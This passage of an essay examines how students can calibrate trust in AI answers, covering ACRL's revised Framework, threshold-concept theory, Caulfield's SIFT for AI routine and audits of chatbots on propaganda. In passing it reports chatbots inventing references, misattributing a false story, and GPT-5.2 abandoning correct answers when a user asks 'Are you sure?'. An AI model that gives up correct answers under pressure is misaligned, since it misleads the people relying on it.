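The verdicts also make more sense as statements about education and responsibility. A scholar can be questioned about a claim and has a reputation to lose. And a student who lets AI do the evaluating won't learn to do it, however well the AI performs. These would be good reasons for a college to leave research and evaluation to people even if AI became better at both, so ACRL doesn't need to base its verdicts on what AI can't do. Doing so is risky, because a student who has seen a chatbot find a real error in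 a paper may stop believing the sound warnings too.

A standing verdict that AI can't evaluate information applies equally to every answer, so it can make students more sceptical but can't help them tell which answers to trust. Suppose a student gives a chatbot a table from a published survey, and it replies that the percentages in one row add up to 112. A student with calibrated trust would check by adding up the row, which takes ten seconds, but one who accepts the verdict has a reason to ignore the reply.

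ACRL's verdict on AI also fits badly with the frame it belongs to, whose central idea is that authority depends on the question. It is reasonable to say that AI is not *inherently* authoritative, since no professor is either. But saying that AI cannot evaluate information ignores differences between systems and between kinds of information. ACRL could have accounted for these differences by asking learners to find out which tasks a system does well, and to check again when the system changes.

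### Guidance for library staff

ACRL had already given its own profession such advice in *AI Competencies for Academic Library Workers* (2025), a separate document for staff. The board approved it on 3 October 2025, according to *ACRL Board of Directors Approves New AI Competencies for Academic Library Workers* (Edwards, 2025). A task force had been working on it since July 2024.

The document begins with five mindsets: curiosity, scepticism, judgement, responsibility and collaboration. It then lists competencies under ethics, knowledge, evaluation and use. Library workers should know, for instance, that a model generates text from patterns and probabilities, and that retrieving documents when a question is asked can make the answer easier to verify. They should also know that tools for detecting AI-written text make mistakes and that people can get around them.

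The part on evaluation is the most relevant to calibrated trust. ACRL expects library workers to consider how accurate and robust a tool is, and to identify its strengths and limits for particular tasks in their jobs. They should also be able to discuss whether its output is good enough given the risks of using it. Automation researchers think about reliance in a similar way. Adopting AI is optional throughout, and a librarian may decide against a tool for ethical or performance reasons.

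ACRL expects librarians to judge each AI tool separately for each task, while students learn under the frame on authority that AI can't critically evaluate information. Perhaps the task forces thought beginners needed a simpler rule. But students also use chatbots for many tasks, and a class could do a basic version of the staff exercise. Each student could ask a chatbot ten questions from their subject, check the answers and compare error rates with students in other subjects. Ten questions are far too few to measure reliability precisely, but they might be enough to show a class that it varies.

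In the staff document, ACRL also admits that no comprehensive set of AI competencies could stay relevant for even a few years, and it leaves out product and model names so that this set lasts longer. The revised Framework leaves them out too, but the warning still applies to it because a statement about what AI cannot do can go out of date as fast as a product name.

### Extend, reword or replace?

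The case for keeping the Framework dates from ChatGPT's first months. Amy James and Ellen Hampton Filgo, librarians at Baylor University, highlighted several dozen passages in the Framework that connected to the chatbot. *Where does ChatGPT fit into the Framework for Information Literacy?* (2023) presents these connections frame by frame. Some support using ChatGPT. For example, a student researching "why aren't college athletes paid?" could ask it for search terms and ways to narrow the topic, which fits the knowledge practice of breaking complex questions into simple ones. Other connections support caution. When James and Filgo asked ChatGPT for scholarly articles, some of those it listed did not exist, and they suggest repeating the experiment in class so that students see this happen.

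ACRL extended the Framework to AI three years after James and Filgo did, but with less enthusiasm. James and Filgo cite the original Framework's disposition to "accept the ambiguity" about the value of information in new formats as confirmation that ChatGPT belongs in the classroom. ACRL's revision replaces "accept" with "recognize". James and Filgo also describe machine learning as very similar to how scholars learn and refine their ideas, whereas ACRL insists on a "distinct difference" between human and artificial processes in its revised frame on information creation.

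The most detailed extension comes from Georgetown University. In *Articulating generative AI information literacy competencies* (2026), Khailova, Wathen and Jones selected fourteen lists and guides on AI literacy, all from autumn 2024 or earlier. They divided up the sources, listed the skills each one recommended, and matched those skills to the six frames. They often disagreed about which frame a skill belonged to, partly because the frames overlap, and resolved these disagreements through discussion.

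The librarians then gave the spreadsheet to ChatGPT and had it combine duplicates, one frame at a time. For one frame, they asked it to reduce fourteen competencies to between three and five. In other prompts, they asked it to criticise its own work as a second expert, or to play three experts who argue until they agree. They then compared the result with the spreadsheet line by line and edited it by hand. They report that ChatGPT saved them a lot of time, but that human oversight mattered more. This was a sensible way to rely on AI, since the task was tedious and they could check the results.

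The result is a list of 19 competencies. Under the frame on authority, learners cross-check AI output against other sources, and work through scenarios to decide where human judgement is necessary and where AI can improve a decision. That second competency is closer to calibrated trust than anything in ACRL's revised frames. Much of the rest concerns ethics, prompt writing and research workflows. Khailova and colleagues acknowledge that librarians already struggle to fit their material into a single class session, so few students are likely to be taught all 19.

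Other librarians think that AI has changed the frames' meaning and that their names should change accordingly. Hovious (2024), in *Information Creation as an AI Prompt*, worries about AI-written fake scholarship. "Paper mills", businesses that produce fraudulent research articles, can use AI to generate convincing papers and data, some of which get into reputable journals. A student who has learned to trust peer review may have no defence against them. Carpenter, writing in 2025, is more concerned with algorithmic bias. Khailova and colleagues list the new names that each proposes:

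| Original frame | Hovious | Carpenter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority Is Constructed and Contextual | Authority Is Unknown | |
| Information Creation as a Process | Information Creation as an AI Prompt | |
| Information Has Value | AI-Generated Information Has What Value | |
| Research as Inquiry | Research as Verification | Prompting as Exploration |
| Scholarship as Conversation | Scholarship as an AI-Generated Conversation | |
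| Searching as Strategic Exploration | Searching as Strategic Prompt | Input Dictates Output |

"Research as Verification" is a useful slogan for anyone working with AI answers. "Authority Is Unknown" seems to me worse than the original, because it removes the idea that a source can be good for one question and poor for another. "Input Dictates Output" may also mislead beginners by suggesting that a wrong answer must come from a bad prompt, when a model can be wrong however well the user phrases the question.

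Kim and Rha (2025), in *Extending the ACRL Framework for Information Literacy in the Age of AI*, keep the Framework's six frames and add two, "Algorithms Reflect Human Values" and "Data Entails Ethical Responsibilities". They chose 24 works from an initial 145, drew about 80 themes from them, and built the new frames from the themes that did not fit the existing six. They excluded works that stress AI's usefulness from the main analysis, or gave them a minor role, arguing that companies and the media already publicise it enough. This method was well suited to finding gaps in the Framework's coverage of bias, surveillance and hidden labour, but it was unlikely to reveal whether the Framework lacks advice on recognising when AI is right.

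The case for a separate framework is that AI literacy needs to be learned in sequence. Hervieux and Wheatley (2024), in *Building an AI Literacy Framework*, point out that learners can take ACRL's frames in any order, but argue that most people must understand what AI is before they can apply other ideas to it. A reader can judge an older source, such as a newspaper article, without knowing how a printing press works, but someone who thinks a chatbot looks up every answer in a database will misjudge it badly. Their framework therefore has six ordered steps: know the basic principles, understand the types of AI, experiment with tools, review the outputs, evaluate the effects on society, and join the public discussion.

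Hervieux and Wheatley based their work on interviews with 15 librarians in Canada and the United States in February 2024. Two-thirds of the librarians had taught AI content in the past year, but only 40% mentioned using the ACRL Framework or a similar one to plan it. Hervieux and Wheatley see this as a sign that librarians need something new. The librarians may equally have been improvising in a hurry, a little over a year after ChatGPT appeared. The sample is small, and some of the librarians were included because they had already given conference talks on teaching AI.

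Their argument about sequence is stronger than the survey evidence, but it has limits. Knowing how a language model works helps a user understand why it makes errors, but not identify which answers contain them. A user who can define machine learning may still not know whether a drug dose is correct. It also isn't clear why this knowledge needs its own framework, since "Information Creation as a Process" already covers how people and machines produce information. ACRL nevertheless modelled the structure of its staff competencies on theirs.

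According to Khailova and colleagues, Montesi and colleagues also want something separate from the Framework. Montesi and colleagues' AILIS 1.0 (2025) is a diagnostic tool that covers technical understanding, use, ethics and critical evaluation. They argue that information literacy alone does not deal adequately with opaque and biased algorithms. Schmidt and colleagues take a middle position. They would keep the Framework for judging information and add a separate guide, called CLEAR, for writing prompts.

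### Evidence from learners

Neither side has much evidence from students. James and Filgo, Hervieux and Wheatley, and Kim and Rha report no tests on learners. Khailova and colleagues survey the whole dispute and mention no teaching trial of the proposals by Hovious, Carpenter or Montesi. ACRL's revision is based on consultation and a literature review.

A writing course has applied the Georgetown competencies. Students used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out which types of source would persuade a particular audience. Claude suggested some they might not have considered, such as city council minutes and reports by the US Congressional Research Service. The instructor said that students chose far more appropriate sources and wrote more persuasively as a result. But the exercise had no comparison group, and it tested whether AI could help students find sources, not whether they could tell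 when Claude was wrong.

Wang and colleagues' AI Literacy Scale (2023), a related instrument, is a 12-item questionnaire on which people rate their own competence with AI. Its developers tested its validity and reliability, but self-ratings are a weak measure of how well teaching works. Students in Brodsky and colleagues' trial of lateral reading greatly overstated how often they checked sources.

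Khailova and colleagues call for a comparison between courses that include their competencies and courses that don't. The comparison would be more informative if it included a third group that follows Hervieux and Wheatley's sequence and ended by giving every student the same mixture of right and wrong AI answers. If all three groups accepted and rejected the same answers, the choice of framework would matter much less than the dispute suggests.

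## Are there threshold concepts for trusting AI?

ACRL calls its six frames threshold concepts, and in 2026 it added AI to them without creating a seventh. Whether AI needs its own depends on what a threshold concept is and how to recognise one. The question matters to a librarian who has only an hour with a class, because if one idea would change how students judge every later AI answer, it deserves most of that hour.

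### Meyer and Land's theory

Meyer and Land developed the theory in *Threshold Concepts and Troublesome Knowledge* (2003), during a British research project on university teaching. They drew on interviews with economics lecturers and comments from colleagues in other subjects. They define a core concept as a building block that students must understand to make progress. A threshold concept also changes how students see the subject. In physics, gravity is a threshold concept, while the centre of gravity is only a core one.

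One of their examples compares two identical cups of hot tea. The first gets milk immediately, and the second gets the same amount a few minutes later. The second cup ends up cooler because the tea without milk stayed hotter and so lost heat faster. Someone who understands this about heat transfer will start to notice a chef's choice of pan as well as the ingredients.

Meyer and Land list five features, and hedge most of them:

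- *Transformative.* The concept changes how learners see the subject, and sometimes how they see themselves. Opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up, teaches economics students to see every choice as a rejection of something else.
- *Probably irreversible.* Learners are unlikely to forget the concept and could unlearn it only with considerable effort. Experts therefore struggle to remember what once confused them.
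- *Integrative.* It reveals connections between things that had seemed separate.
- *Possibly bounded.* It may mark the edge of a discipline. A colleague told Meyer and Land that cultural studies depends on breaking down the barrier between high and popular culture, an idea that would undermine English literature as a subject.
- *Potentially troublesome.* It can seem alien or even absurd. Many physics students struggle to accept that the net force on a car moving at constant velocity is zero.

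Learners who find a concept troublesome can get stuck in what Meyer and Land call a liminal state, in which they partly understand the concept and may imitate people who understand it fully. The econometrician Peter Kennedy, whom Meyer and Land quote, saw this in statistics courses. Most students could run a regression and test a hypothesis, but they saw statistics as just a collection of techniques and did not grasp the sampling distribution, which describes how an estimate would vary across repeated samples.

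Land, Meyer and Baillie (2010), in *Editors’ Preface*, later arranged the features into three stages of a journey. In the preliminal stage, a troublesome idea unsettles what learners believed. In the liminal stage, they fit the new idea in and let go of the old view, sometimes with a sense of loss. In the postliminal stage, they think and talk about the subject differently. Land and colleagues add that learners often go back and forth between stages.

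### How librarians chose their concepts

*Threshold Concepts and Information Literacy* (Townsend, Brunetti and Hofer, 2011) draws on a required course that the three librarians taught at California State University, East Bay. Adding a blog and wikis had made students more engaged but no more competent. The librarians then looked for topics that confused even diligent students. One student had asked how a journal differed from a website, a reasonable question when both appear in the same browser window. The librarians decided that students needed to see a format as the result of a process, and they spent months debating this and other candidates before proposing four threshold concepts.

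For *Troublesome Concepts and Information Literacy* (2012), Hofer, Townsend and Brunetti asked other librarians where students got stuck. Fifty-nine replied, giving 152 answers. The survey didn't mention threshold concepts, because the researchers thought nobody could absorb the theory in ten minutes. They sorted the answers into themes themselves and arrived at seven concepts, several of which they had proposed before the survey. They acknowledge that other analysts might have reached different conclusions from the same data.

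Finally came a Delphi study, a method in which researchers question a panel of experts repeatedly and show them the group's answers between rounds, so that opinions can converge. According to Townsend, Hofer and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Threshold Concepts for Information Literacy*, the panel agreed unanimously that the approach held promise for teaching information literacy. It discussed more than fifty candidates and settled on six, which appear in a conference handout by Townsend (2015). ACRL's authors knew of the study while it was still in progress, and ACRL says that it treats the frames as threshold concepts mainly because of this group's work. The four lists correspond roughly as follows:

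| Own teaching, 2011 | Survey, 2012 | Delphi study | The Framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Authority | Authority | Authority Is Constructed and Contextual |
| Format as process | Format as process | Format | Information Creation as a Process |
| Information as a commodity | Information as a commodity | Information commodities | Information Has Value |
| Primary sources and disciplinarity | Primary sources | — | — |
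| — | Research solves problems | Research process | Research as Inquiry |
| — | Database structure; metadata | Information structures | Searching as Strategic Exploration |
| — | — | Scholarly discourse | Scholarship as Conversation |

Three of the ideas appear in every list, which is some evidence that they matter. But the same few people worked on the first three lists and influenced the fourth, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

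### Objections to the theory

Rowbottom, O'Donnell and other critics complain that the theory doesn't specify how much of each feature a concept must have to qualify. The definition is so hedged that it is hard to imagine evidence that would rule a candidate out.

Librarians have ruled out candidate threshold concepts, but by a stricter standard than Meyer and Land's. Townsend and colleagues considered "Let's go to the library!", the realisation that the library is part of research and that its staff will help. They judged that it met four of the criteria but rejected it because it wasn't part of the content of information science. They therefore treated boundedness as essential, whereas Meyer and Land say only that it may be common. Meyer and Land also kept opportunity cost as an example while conceding that it might not be integrative.

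One reply is that the features are meant to help teachers decide what to teach and don't need to work as a strict test. Townsend and colleagues say the approach led them to cut material that no longer mattered from their course. That is a benefit, but any good method of setting priorities might have produced it. Their 2011 article didn't measure whether students learned more.

Another objection is that agreement among experts doesn't show what learners must grasp. The Delphi researchers chose panellists largely for their publications, presentations and professional activity. In public notes on the study, posted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2016), a reader who works on a university library's search system doubted that these criteria distinguish expertise from prominence. He also noted the researchers' admission that the panel's lack of technical expertise may have influenced its choices.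 He thought the concept about database structures fit worst with how the users he studied understood search.

The example of the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study supports the doubt about experts. A panel of them might well have agreed that references and credentials are important, but these were among the things that misled them about the splinter group of paediatricians.

Defenders can reply that beginners can't name a concept they haven't grasped, so someone else has to propose it. This is a good reason to start with experts, but not to rely on them alone. Meyer and Land left open whether students experience the thresholds that their teachers perceive, and Land and colleagues say that later work has added evidence from students. Information literacy lacks evidence that students get stuck without a given concept and move on once they acquire it.

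Such evidence is hard to collect because a student in the liminal state can imitate understanding. A student who writes "authority is contextual" in an essay may only have learned what the teacher likes to read. Townsend's handout recommends informal assignments in which students engage with the idea, and marking rules such as citation style separately. Teachers can also check which AI answers students accept, since a student who recites the concept but accepts every answer hasn't grasped it in any useful sense.

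None of the five features requires a concept to be true, which is a more serious problem for AI. A conspiracy theory can transform how someone sees the news, connect events that seemed unrelated and be very hard to unlearn. This hardly matters in physics, because physicists had tested the theory of gravity long before anyone called it a threshold concept, but ideas about AI have had much less testing. "A good prompt gets a good answer" and "AI can't evaluate information" are both false as general rules, yet either could change how a student sees chatbots for years.

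Meyer and Land also worry about whose threshold concepts are taught, since the choice can reflect who has power over the curriculum. Townsend and colleagues answer with cultural studies scholar Glynis Cousin's argument that higher education should raise fundamental questions in students. But students can only question an idea if their teacher presents it as open to question, and a threshold concept is by definition something the teacher wants them to accept.

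### Candidate concepts for AI

At least one group has applied the theory to AI directly. In *AI literacy as a threshold concept*, Felder, Callegaro and Heuss (2024) propose treating the whole of AI literacy as one threshold concept, and use a research project from 2023/24 to explore how universities could teach it that way. They start from this proposal and do not look for the particular ideas on which learners get stuck. Hofer and colleagues had already criticised treating the whole of information literacy as a threshold concept, pointing out that opportunity cost is a threshold concept but economics is not. AI literacy, as Felder and colleagues define it, includes recognising AI tools, understanding how they work and considering their ethics, and a student could manage any one of these without the others.

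In *Identifying the components of foundational Artificial Intelligence (AI) literacy*, MacCallum, Parsons and Mohaghegh used the Delphi method to ask 17 AI experts what a curriculum should contain, including knowledge and skills. This is a broader question than which concepts are threshold concepts, because much of a curriculum would be core concepts in Meyer and Land's sense.

A search for threshold concepts could start with three more specific ideas. The verdicts below rest on argument and not on data from learners.

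| | An answer is generated, not looked up | Fluent wording is no evidence of accuracy | Reliability belongs to a system and a task together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| Irreversible | Probably | As knowledge, but perhaps not as a habit | Probably |
| Integrative | Strongly | Weakly | Yes |
| Bounded | Mostly to computer science | No | Loosely, to research on automation |
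| Troublesome | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The idea that answers are generated explains the most. It connects faults that otherwise look unrelated, such as invented references and wrong birthdays for obscure people. It is troublesome because years of using search engines suggest the opposite. One librarian in Hofer and colleagues' survey mentioned research in which students believed Google creates all the websites it lists. Chatbot users can make the reverse mistake and assume a system is finding text when it is writing it.

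The simple form of this idea is only partly true, however, because a grounded answer starts with a search. Students need the more careful version, that the model composes the wording even when the facts come from a document. They also need to know whether the answer they are reading is grounded. The idea may not need its own frame, because it applies what librarians already teach about formats, which is to ask how something was made before judging it by its appearance.

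The point about fluency is more like a useful warning than a threshold concept. Most people already know that a smooth talker can be wrong. Applying this to chatbots is difficult because fluency is often a sign of knowledge in people. Someone who explains tax law clearly has usually studied it. Checklists that ask about spelling mistakes reinforce the habit of judging answers by their polish. A student may therefore agree with the warning in class and still be swayed by a polished answer later. The psychologist David Perkins, on whom Meyer and Land rely, calls such knowledge inert, meaning that it goes unused until a quiz or a direct prompt calls for it. The warning also does little to help people recognise right answers, which are usually fluent too.

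The third idea, which is the closest to calibrated trust, is to ask "How often is it right about this kind of thing?" instead of "Can I trust this chatbot?" People find this difficult because they are used to judging a person's general competence, and assume that anyone who can do something hard can also do what seems easier. This assumption fails for AI, which has settled famous problems in mathematics but can be bad at choosing the better of two research proposals.

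The frame "Authority Is Constructed and Contextual" arguably applies to AI already, since it explains why the limits of a source's knowledge matter, but it doesn't help students find those limits in a chatbot. A student who knows not to ask a beekeeper about infant nutrition should also know not to ask a chatbot about everything. But a beekeeper's occupation gives a rough idea of what she knows, whereas a chatbot answers questions about bees, infant nutrition and case law in the same tone.

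Finding them requires the concept that Kennedy's students lacked, the sampling distribution. One answer from a chatbot is like a single draw from all the answers it might give to questions of that kind, and a user who doesn't see this will trust or dismiss the system because of one answer. This concept is a strong candidate for what people must grasp before they can use the third idea. It comes from statistics, so a strict reading of "bounded" would require librarians to leave it to another department, and a looser reading seems better for that reason.

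### Crossing once and revising often

Learners cross a threshold once, but AI systems keep changing. Suppose a student asked ChatGPT for scholarly articles in 2023, as James and Filgo suggested, and discovered that some of them didn't exist. If she concluded that chatbots make up references, she may believe this for life, even though companies keep replacing their chatbots. Irreversibility is useful for a concept like opportunity cost, which will mean the same thing in thirty years, but it is a disadvantage for a belief about a particular AI system.

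The solution is to separate the concept from the estimate. Someone who understands that exchange rates float no longer expects a euro to have a fixed price in dollars, but still has to look up today's rate. Similarly, a user could grasp once and for all that an AI system's reliability varies with the task and the version, and still have to find out how reliable it is now. Such a user isn't stuck in the liminal state, where learners don't yet understand what they are looking at. The user knows what to ask but has an outdated answer.

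On its own, the need to keep revising trust is too general to be the lasting insight. It applies equally to restaurants and medicines, and a person can agree with it for years without revising anything. It can even make calibration worse, because a user who loses trust after every error and regains it after every success is revising constantly, but mostly in response to chance. The insight needs to include what counts as a reason to revise, such as a new model, a different kind of task or a fresh set of checked answers. It then extends the third idea by adding a version to the system and the task.

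ACRL's revised text contains something similar in its introduction, but not in a frame. The introduction says that metaliteracy requires "ongoing adaptation" to technologies such as AI. Metaliteracy is an approach that adds shared production of information and reflection on one's own thinking to the traditional skills. ACRL also says that learning continues after a person has crossed a threshold. Neither remark specifies when a student should adapt, or on what evidence.

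An experiment could test whether the extended idea works as a threshold concept. Researchers could take a chatbot that is good at history and poor at chemistry, and teach one group of students just those two facts. A second group would learn that reliability depends on the task and the version, and would practise estimating it from checked answers. A month later, the researchers would announce an update and switch both groups to a model with the opposite strengths. If the second group had crossed a threshold, its members would start checking again without a reminder, and would soon accept more correct chemistry answers and fewer wrong history answers than the first group.

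## Which source-checking habits still work on AI answers?

A student who understands that an AI system's reliability varies with the task still has to decide what to do with a particular answer. A librarian might tell her to compare it with other sources, trace it to its origin, ask how it was produced, and check more carefully when more depends on it. All of this advice still works for AI answers, with some adjustments.

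### Old habits, new targets

Lateral reading still works on AI answers because a chatbot's answer, like a web page, gives few signs of its own reliability. Fact checkers searched for the organisation behind a site, but chatbot users have to search for the claim itself, because knowing that OpenAI makes ChatGPT doesn't help much in judging one particular answer. Searching in one's own words is safer. In Aslett and colleagues' experiments, people who pasted in a false headline usually got some unreliable sites in their results.

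Tracing a claim to its source matters because a chatbot can repeat a false attribution. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video imitating the magazine. Looking for the original article would have shown that it didn't exist.

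With AI answers, asking how information was made means asking whether the system searched for documents or answered from training alone. That difference changed how much Mike Caulfield, the creator of SIFT, relied on chatbots. ChatGPT failed all his standard tests in November 2022 and he thought it was "junk", he told Panke in *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*. After companies added web search, he began turning to chatbots first for any question with depth. He remains wary of how they handle provenance, which he called "a bolt on afterthought" on the podcast Teaching in Higher Ed.

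Caulfield's advice on effort has not changed either. He compares checking to brushing teeth, which works better briefly every day than thoroughly at weekends, and tells people to check whatever they plan to share or react to strongly. The advice about sharing suits AI answers better than the advice about strong reactions. People often write false posts to provoke, so anger is a useful warning there, but a wrong dosage in a chatbot's answer doesn't make anyone angry. The user has to consider what would happen if the answer were wrong.

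Quick checks can also miss errors that come late in an answer. When Caulfield tested a long fact-checking prompt on Google's Gemini 2.5, the invented links appeared only around the tenth or eleventh. He says he would have recommended Gemini if he had clicked just the first few.

### From SIFT to "SIFT for AI"

From 2022 people kept asking Caulfield what SIFT for AI would look like, and he kept replying that SIFT needed no changes. He gave in after a conference in October 2024. As he recalls in *SIFT for AI*, he realised that teachers didn't want a replacement for SIFT. They wanted something equally short for working with chatbots. By November 2025 he was teaching three moves, which Simmons University's *Critical Thinking in the Age of AI* describes in its account of his lecture there:

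- Get it in. Give the AI the claim and its context. A traditional search needs a few good keywords, but here more words help.
- Track it down. Pick one piece of the answer and check that it has an original source.
- Follow up. Ask a neutral question, such as what evidence there is for and against the claim. If the story is still developing, ask for the latest information.

He demonstrates the moves in Google's AI Mode, which searches the web and writes an answer with links. He chose it because it is free and needs no account. He had earlier written a prompt of about 3,500 words for paid chatbots, but realised most people would never paste it in.

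In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, Caulfield combines these moves with the original four:

| SIFT | SIFT for AI |
| --- | --- |
| Stop | Stop and get it in: enter the claim the quickest way, without worrying about the wording |
| Investigate the source | Investigate the evidence: ask follow-up questions that gather and sort the evidence |
| Find better coverage | Find better sources: ask for the most academic or most recent ones, and about any you don't recognise |
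| Trace claims to the original context | Track it down: open the links and check that the AI has represented them accurately |

The biggest change is that checking the evidence now comes before investigating the source. Caulfield gives two reasons, and the first is that the person who shares a claim online is rarely worth investigating any more. In 2023 he led a study of news on Twitter about the 7 October massacre. Over three days, relevant posts from the six news organisations with the most subscribers drew 112 million views, while posts from seven accounts that existed only on Twitter and mostly shared unsourced information drew 1.6 billion. Social media platforms demote links, many news sites charge for access, and short videos seldom name a source. Caulfield compares asking about the credentials of someone who repeats a claim on TikTok to running after the mailman to ask what he knows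 about the oil industry because he delivered a leaflet about it.

Caulfield's second reason concerns how AI search works. On a traditional search engine, people learn what others say about a claim by finding other sources. An AI answer summarises what others say before the user has opened any sources. He therefore splits "find better coverage" into a move about the claim and a move about sources.

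The new order may not suit every subject. In the comments on Caulfield's proposal, a science educator pointed out that the evidence on real scientific issues is often too difficult for students, but that they could still make progress by checking who was behind a claim. Caulfield agreed that lessons about sources had been the easiest and had built confidence. He added that students can use the last three moves in any order.

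A more basic limitation is that the routine is mainly for checking claims that people bring to an AI from elsewhere. Many people instead ask a chatbot for a fact, so the chatbot is the source and there is no TikTok video to set aside. When a reader raised this, Caulfield replied that he thought the approach would also work for open-ended questions, but he found it harder to test on them.

The order also keeps people inside the AI for longer, because "Track it down", the only move that requires leaving it, comes last. Caulfield tells users that every step has value and that they may stop early. This is sensible for idle curiosity, but someone who always stops after the second move never learns how often the AI misreports its sources, which they need to know to calibrate their trust in it.

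The Digital Inquiry Group, which grew out of Sam Wineburg's research team at Stanford, centres its lesson *AI Chatbot Claims* on lateral reading. Students learn how chatbots produce information and then check a chatbot's claims against other sources. The lesson has students investigate the chatbot itself, whereas Caulfield's routine mostly uses the chatbot as a tool for investigating other things. The lesson is therefore closer to the problem of calibrated trust, and lateral reading has worked in trials on websites. Caulfield's routine fits better with how people now look things up, but he calls it a draft that he would like to test in classrooms, and he discloses that it builds partly on work that Google funded.

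### The chocolate exercise

Caulfield's best classroom example of the method is an exercise he ran at two colleges in November 2025. It begins with a news story about a study that seems to show eating chocolate improves memory.

1. Participants click a link that brings up AI Mode's first response to the story. They don't read it. Caulfield treats a first response as the AI getting its bearings, and tells people to "throw the first response away" unless it happens to contain exactly what they need.
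2. They track down the study. AI Mode links to a news site called Study Finds, which in turn links to the journal article. Caulfield says that this detour is common, so students should expect to click more than once.
3. The teacher asks some simple questions about the article. Is it recent? Yes. Is it in a journal? Yes. Do its highlights mention chocolate? No, they mention flavanols, which are compounds found in cocoa.
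4. Students ask AI Mode to evaluate the evidence for a claim, in a table that matches evidence to rebuttals and rates its strength. They have to word the claim themselves. One might ask whether this study shows that chocolate increases recall, and another whether eating chocolate improves memory in general.
5. In pairs, they compare tables and discuss what they find convincing. One table suggested that the bitter taste of the flavanols might cause some of the effect, so a student could ask whether sweetened chocolate would still work. Another row cited a long-term study of older adults, but they had taken supplements and not eaten chocolate.
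6. They find out who paid for the research. When Caulfield asked whether the chocolate industry had funded it, the AI found the conflict-of-interest statement and answered no.

Students make the most useful discovery, that the study is about flavanols, in the third step, after leaving the AI to look at the article. A student who had gone straight to the table could have missed it. The table raises good questions, but its ratings of strength also come from the AI and may be unreliable. Students who copy the ratings are relying on the AI's judgment, which they could check by opening the article to see if it really says that about bitterness.

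Caulfield expects people to object that the AI is doing the students' thinking. He replies that beginners could not have produced the table anyway, because recognizing the important questions about a study takes years of experience. But they can verify and discuss its contents, and he hopes that with guidance they will learn to ask such questions themselves. This is plausible when a teacher leads the discussion, but it is less clear what someone would learn by making such tables alone.

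### Asking a neutral follow-up question

Caulfield found that almost any neutral follow-up question improved AI Mode's answers. In summer 2025 he was working with Google on Super Searchers, a programme that teaches people to evaluate information online, and looking for the simplest way to make answers more relevant, complete and accurate. He ran more than a thousand tests and scored them with a program he had built to grade answers automatically. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he reports that even "What should a person know about this issue?" led to better answers on average. Questions about evidence were the most useful for the kind of checking he teaches.

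Caulfield illustrates this with a social media post that blamed Bowlero, a company that buys up bowling alleys, for the decline of bowling leagues. AI Mode's first answer largely restated the post. When he then asked for the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play, it gave both sides, including a claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling can bring in about $60,000, while a league brings in about $50,000 in 36 weeks. Asking the second question without the first produced an answer aimed more at someone deciding whether to go bowling that night. Many of the two-sided answer's citations were to the discussion site Reddit, and Caulfield says he would trace the $60,000 figure before relying on it.

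*Is the LLM response wrong* (Willison, 2025) describes another of his examples, in which AI Mode occasionally accepted a fake photograph as real. When asked for the evidence for and against its authenticity, AI Mode firmly concluded that the photograph was fake.

Caulfield tests a prompt by first investigating a difficult claim thoroughly himself. He then decides which evidence a good answer must include and which positions would be reasonable, and compares the AI's output with a reference response. This is more careful than judging answers by how good they look, but he gives no figures for the thousand tests and doesn't separate accuracy from completeness. A second answer could score higher because it covers more evidence, yet contain just as many errors. His tests are good enough evidence to justify asking a follow-up question, which takes only seconds, but they don't show how much more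 a user should trust the second answer than the first.

The follow-up question also has to be neutral. In a minimal test that Caulfield lists in *The End(s) of Argument*, "Are you sure?" was a bad follow-up. Digital Journal reports company research in which such challenges sometimes made OpenAI's GPT-5.2 abandon correct answers.

### Can AI do the checking?

If chatbots are good at evaluating claims, people could use them to check what they read elsewhere. NPR tested this with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to four search engines and six popular chatbots with web access.

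An answer counted as a successful debunking if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots managed this about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot pointed out that the premise was wrong. Caulfield told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a traditional search engine "would be ecstatic".

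To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only the worst failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant results on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often. The standard was fairly generous to the search engines, because one sound link let them pass even if a user would have clicked on another.

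The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both chatbots and ordinary results. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which it produced a summary. "AI" is therefore too broad a category for deciding what to trust, even within one company's products. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links. NPR did find some such answers. Meta AI's answer about the Ukrainian soldiers, for example, cautioned that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

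A larger gap in the audit is that all 15 stories were false, so NPR measured whether chatbots reject false claims but not whether they also confirm true stories that sound unlikely. The stories were also easier to check than many everyday questions because NewsGuard had already investigated them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are less accurate when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful.

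Within those limits, the audit supports using a chatbot with web access as a first step in checking a political rumour. Caulfield now prefers to start this way on subjects outside his expertise. One advantage is that chatbots search in many languages, and he recalls cases where the only debunking of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish.

### What remains when the AI is gone

A fact-checking tool can help people reach correct verdicts without teaching them to judge claims on their own. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested for both effects with 961 American adults, using a fact-checking system of the same name that retrieves evidence from the web. One group received the system's verdict on each claim with supporting sources. A second group explored the evidence with the system's help, choosing whether to look into the source, earlier fact-checks or opposing arguments. A third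 group searched on their own with their usual tools, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, those who returned judged five new claims without help.

| Group | Accuracy right after the task | Accuracy on new claims, ten days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Althea's verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration with Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
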